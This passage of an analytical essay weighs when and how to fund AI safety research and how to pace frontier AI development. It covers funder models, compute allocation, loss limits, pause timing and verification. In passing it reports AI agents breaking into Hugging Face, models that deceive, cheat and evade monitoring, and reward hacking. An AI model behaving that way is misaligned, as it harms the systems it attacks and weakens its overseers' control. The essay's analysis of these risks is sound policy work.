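One difference between the models is what money is good for after AGI. In Dickens's model, surviving funders benefit from whatever they have left, so each dollar spent on research has a cost even in the best outcome. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about making AGI go well. When Dickens tried that assumption in an earlier draft, spending in the model was much higher each decade, and sometimes all the money was spent at once. A charity devoted entirely to AI safety is closer to Cook and Corlouer's funder, while a foundation that also pays for hospitals and schools is closer to Dickens's.

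The models also differ on how quickly funders can turn money into research. Dickens's model assumes funders can buy any amount of research instantly, so it understates the harm of waiting. In Cook and Corlouer's model, each additional dollar in a given year achieves less, so spending achieves more when spread over many years. Neither model includes a project like the foundation's, which takes three years however much money it gets.

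Both models assume a single decision-maker who controls the whole field's money, and both depend on guesses. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their model represents other people's research poorly, and they encourage readers to enter their own numbers. Neither model's results cover a funder in December 2026 who expects AGI within two years.

### What society should pay

Those models start with a fixed amount of money, but in 2025 the economist Charles Jones asked how much society should spend to reduce AI's risk to human life. For comparison, he cited Covid-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

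The argument is based on how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spending 1% of American GDP each year would cost about $900 per person annually, or $9,000 over ten years. That would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of dying by at least 0.09 percentage points.

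Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified even if people give no weight to future generations. In the United States this would be about $300 billion a year, thousands of times what the donors in Cook and Corlouer's estimate spent. The conclusion depends on whether more money lowers the risk. Nobody knows how to spend $300 billion on safety research in a year, and each dollar in the first year would probably achieve far less than the average dollar does now. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, should pay for the work.

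### Dividing a company's computing power

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how companies could divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers once AI can automate programming. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and after 18 months the company has AI that outperforms top experts. Total computing power doubles every six months.

The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Its monthly rate is

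(*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger from every later model. Slower progress leaves more time to build up *S*, but it also adds months of exposure to *h*.

The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan stresses that it is a scenario and not an estimate. In the same example, the chance falls to about 40% if the government caps each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors. Gan chooses to treat this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The results depend on these judgements, so they are not evidence for them.

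Gan then supposes that customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during those 18 months. If safety gets the same share of computing power throughout, this is enough to raise that share from 5% to almost 15%. Safety knowledge then grows only 36% faster, because half of the original learning needed no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of that computing power. If the company puts more of the additional computing power into safety at the start, a 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%.

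Early safety work does well in the model because knowledge protects against every later danger, and because computing power can't be saved. Unlike money, which can earn interest until it is spent, an unused hour on a chip can't be stored for next year. The model also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, and the case for early spending would be weaker without this assumption.

Taking computing power for safety research from capability research rather than from customers gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays better services. Which choice harms customers less depends mainly on how much of the company's computing power could serve them once capability research ends. In Gan's baseline, the dividing line is 63.5%. If customers could use more than that, taking computing power from them now harms them less. But if capability research already takes more than about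 64% of the total, cutting that research harms them less. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its capability research may take that much.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Slowing capability development would also change the best time to spend. In the two-period example, lowering the chance of an early rise from 75% to 50% would cut the best share of the budget to spend early from 80% to 50%. The same budget would be worth 26% more, because more of the late work would be ready in time.

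In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for "pacing", or slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI's growing role in building its successors had sharply sped up progress since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

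Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the models of the time. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the essay's call, while the Chinese newspaper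 Global Times described it as an attempt to hold China back.

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic also announced that it was delaying the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, and it wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

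Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original date and can't check the delay. Anthropic also decides for itself which work is exempt from the 14-day wait as safety research. The embedded evaluators could answer part of this objection if they published the dates and checked how Anthropic classifies its research. Even so, six weeks would make almost no difference to a three-year study, while the year or two Amodei hopes for could decide whether the foundation's results arrive in time.

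Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports distinguishing pacing from a pause but complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Leicht expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version later if nobody works out the details now. A funder could pay for that work, which needs lawyers and engineers more than new AI models.

### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's November post suggests one possible limit. Companies would agree not to go beyond a certain pretraining loss, along with other measures, until people reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The milestone could be a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. According to thezvi, Altman hoped companies would agree on common limits.

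This would tie the pace of development to the progress of safety research, so companies that wanted to move faster would have a reason to fund it. It would also apply no matter how much of the research AI was doing. But OpenAI acknowledges that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it misses gains from written reasoning.

Kaplan shares the aim of avoiding self-improvement without human oversight but doubts that loss is a good basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's index:

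| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase high scores or develop other unwanted aims, so the limit might encourage a riskier kind of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, which is that companies could find better training methods while they wait. They could then apply all the improvements at once when the limit rose, which might produce the sudden jump the limit was meant to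 prevent.

Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, though worse than other pacing proposals.

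These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, which OpenAI did not propose. Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor. A limit on training compute would also have gaps, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

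### Pausing early or late

Limiting risk directly would avoid some of these problems, if anyone could measure the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a rule that caps the chance of catastrophe at roughly 1% a month. The rule also limits the delay to any milestone to 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

In the scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety work, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if safety research used all the computing power, this would take at least 17.2 months at the assumed productivity, which nobody has measured. The company has 30 months, so the plan is impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

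One plan that can meet both conditions puts all the computing power into safety first and develops capability later. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts developing capability a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety research. At the lowest productivity for which the plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the baseline, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services. At the assumed productivity, the version with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start, and customers lose 4.1%.

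In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom argues that under many assumptions, people should move quickly until AGI is ready and then pause briefly before using it widely. During the pause, researchers could study the actual system, and it could help them. Bostrom expects safety progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that, so the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

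Gan's plan relies on early safety knowledge helping to make later models safe, while Bostrom's relies on researchers learning much more from the last model than they could from earlier ones. Whether to pause early or late therefore depends largely on the fourth premise, that early results still apply later. A late pause also requires companies to notice that they have reached AGI and stop before it is too dangerous. If AI is improving itself quickly by then, they may have only weeks to do this.

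### The cost of delay

Bostrom's case for speed rests on the lives that superintelligence might save. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

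(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, but almost everyone who favours pacing wants to build it later. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, and with 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Gan's scenario assumes that a well-used year lowers the chance of catastrophe by 35 percentage points. If safety research were useless, a year's delay wouldn't lower the chance at all and would only lead to more deaths.

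Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. Giving weight to future generations makes caution more valuable, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a delay would only postpone the benefits. In 2003, Bostrom found that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that view if they lowered the risk. In the new paper, he also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

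### Competition and verification

A slowdown in one country could also hand the lead to another. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this fear is exaggerated. It estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy or learn from them. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change. Restricting computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead more, but probably not eliminate it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likewise thinks that the American lead is larger than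 Amodei suggests and that competition with China is a weaker objection to a pause.

The lead still limits how long one country can wait. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. Some domestic rules can even increase the danger to the world. A monthly cap on risk slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, and a follower with less safety knowledge may then catch up. Rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for safety and for customers spread the delay more evenly.

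If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each could advance in secret. As their computing power grows during the pause, a cheater would need less time to catch up or pull ahead, so each side would have to watch the other more closely. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs for 18.9 months. If both countries also carry out safety research that the other can verify, it lasts 25.5 months. Halving monitoring costs, without that research, extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling them makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

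The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is almost twice as long as the longest of these periods. The figures depend on invented national payoffs, but any long pause will need cheap ways to inspect chips and data centres. Inspectors would need these methods before the pause began, so funders who want a pause to be possible in the 2030s would have to fund that work well beforehand.
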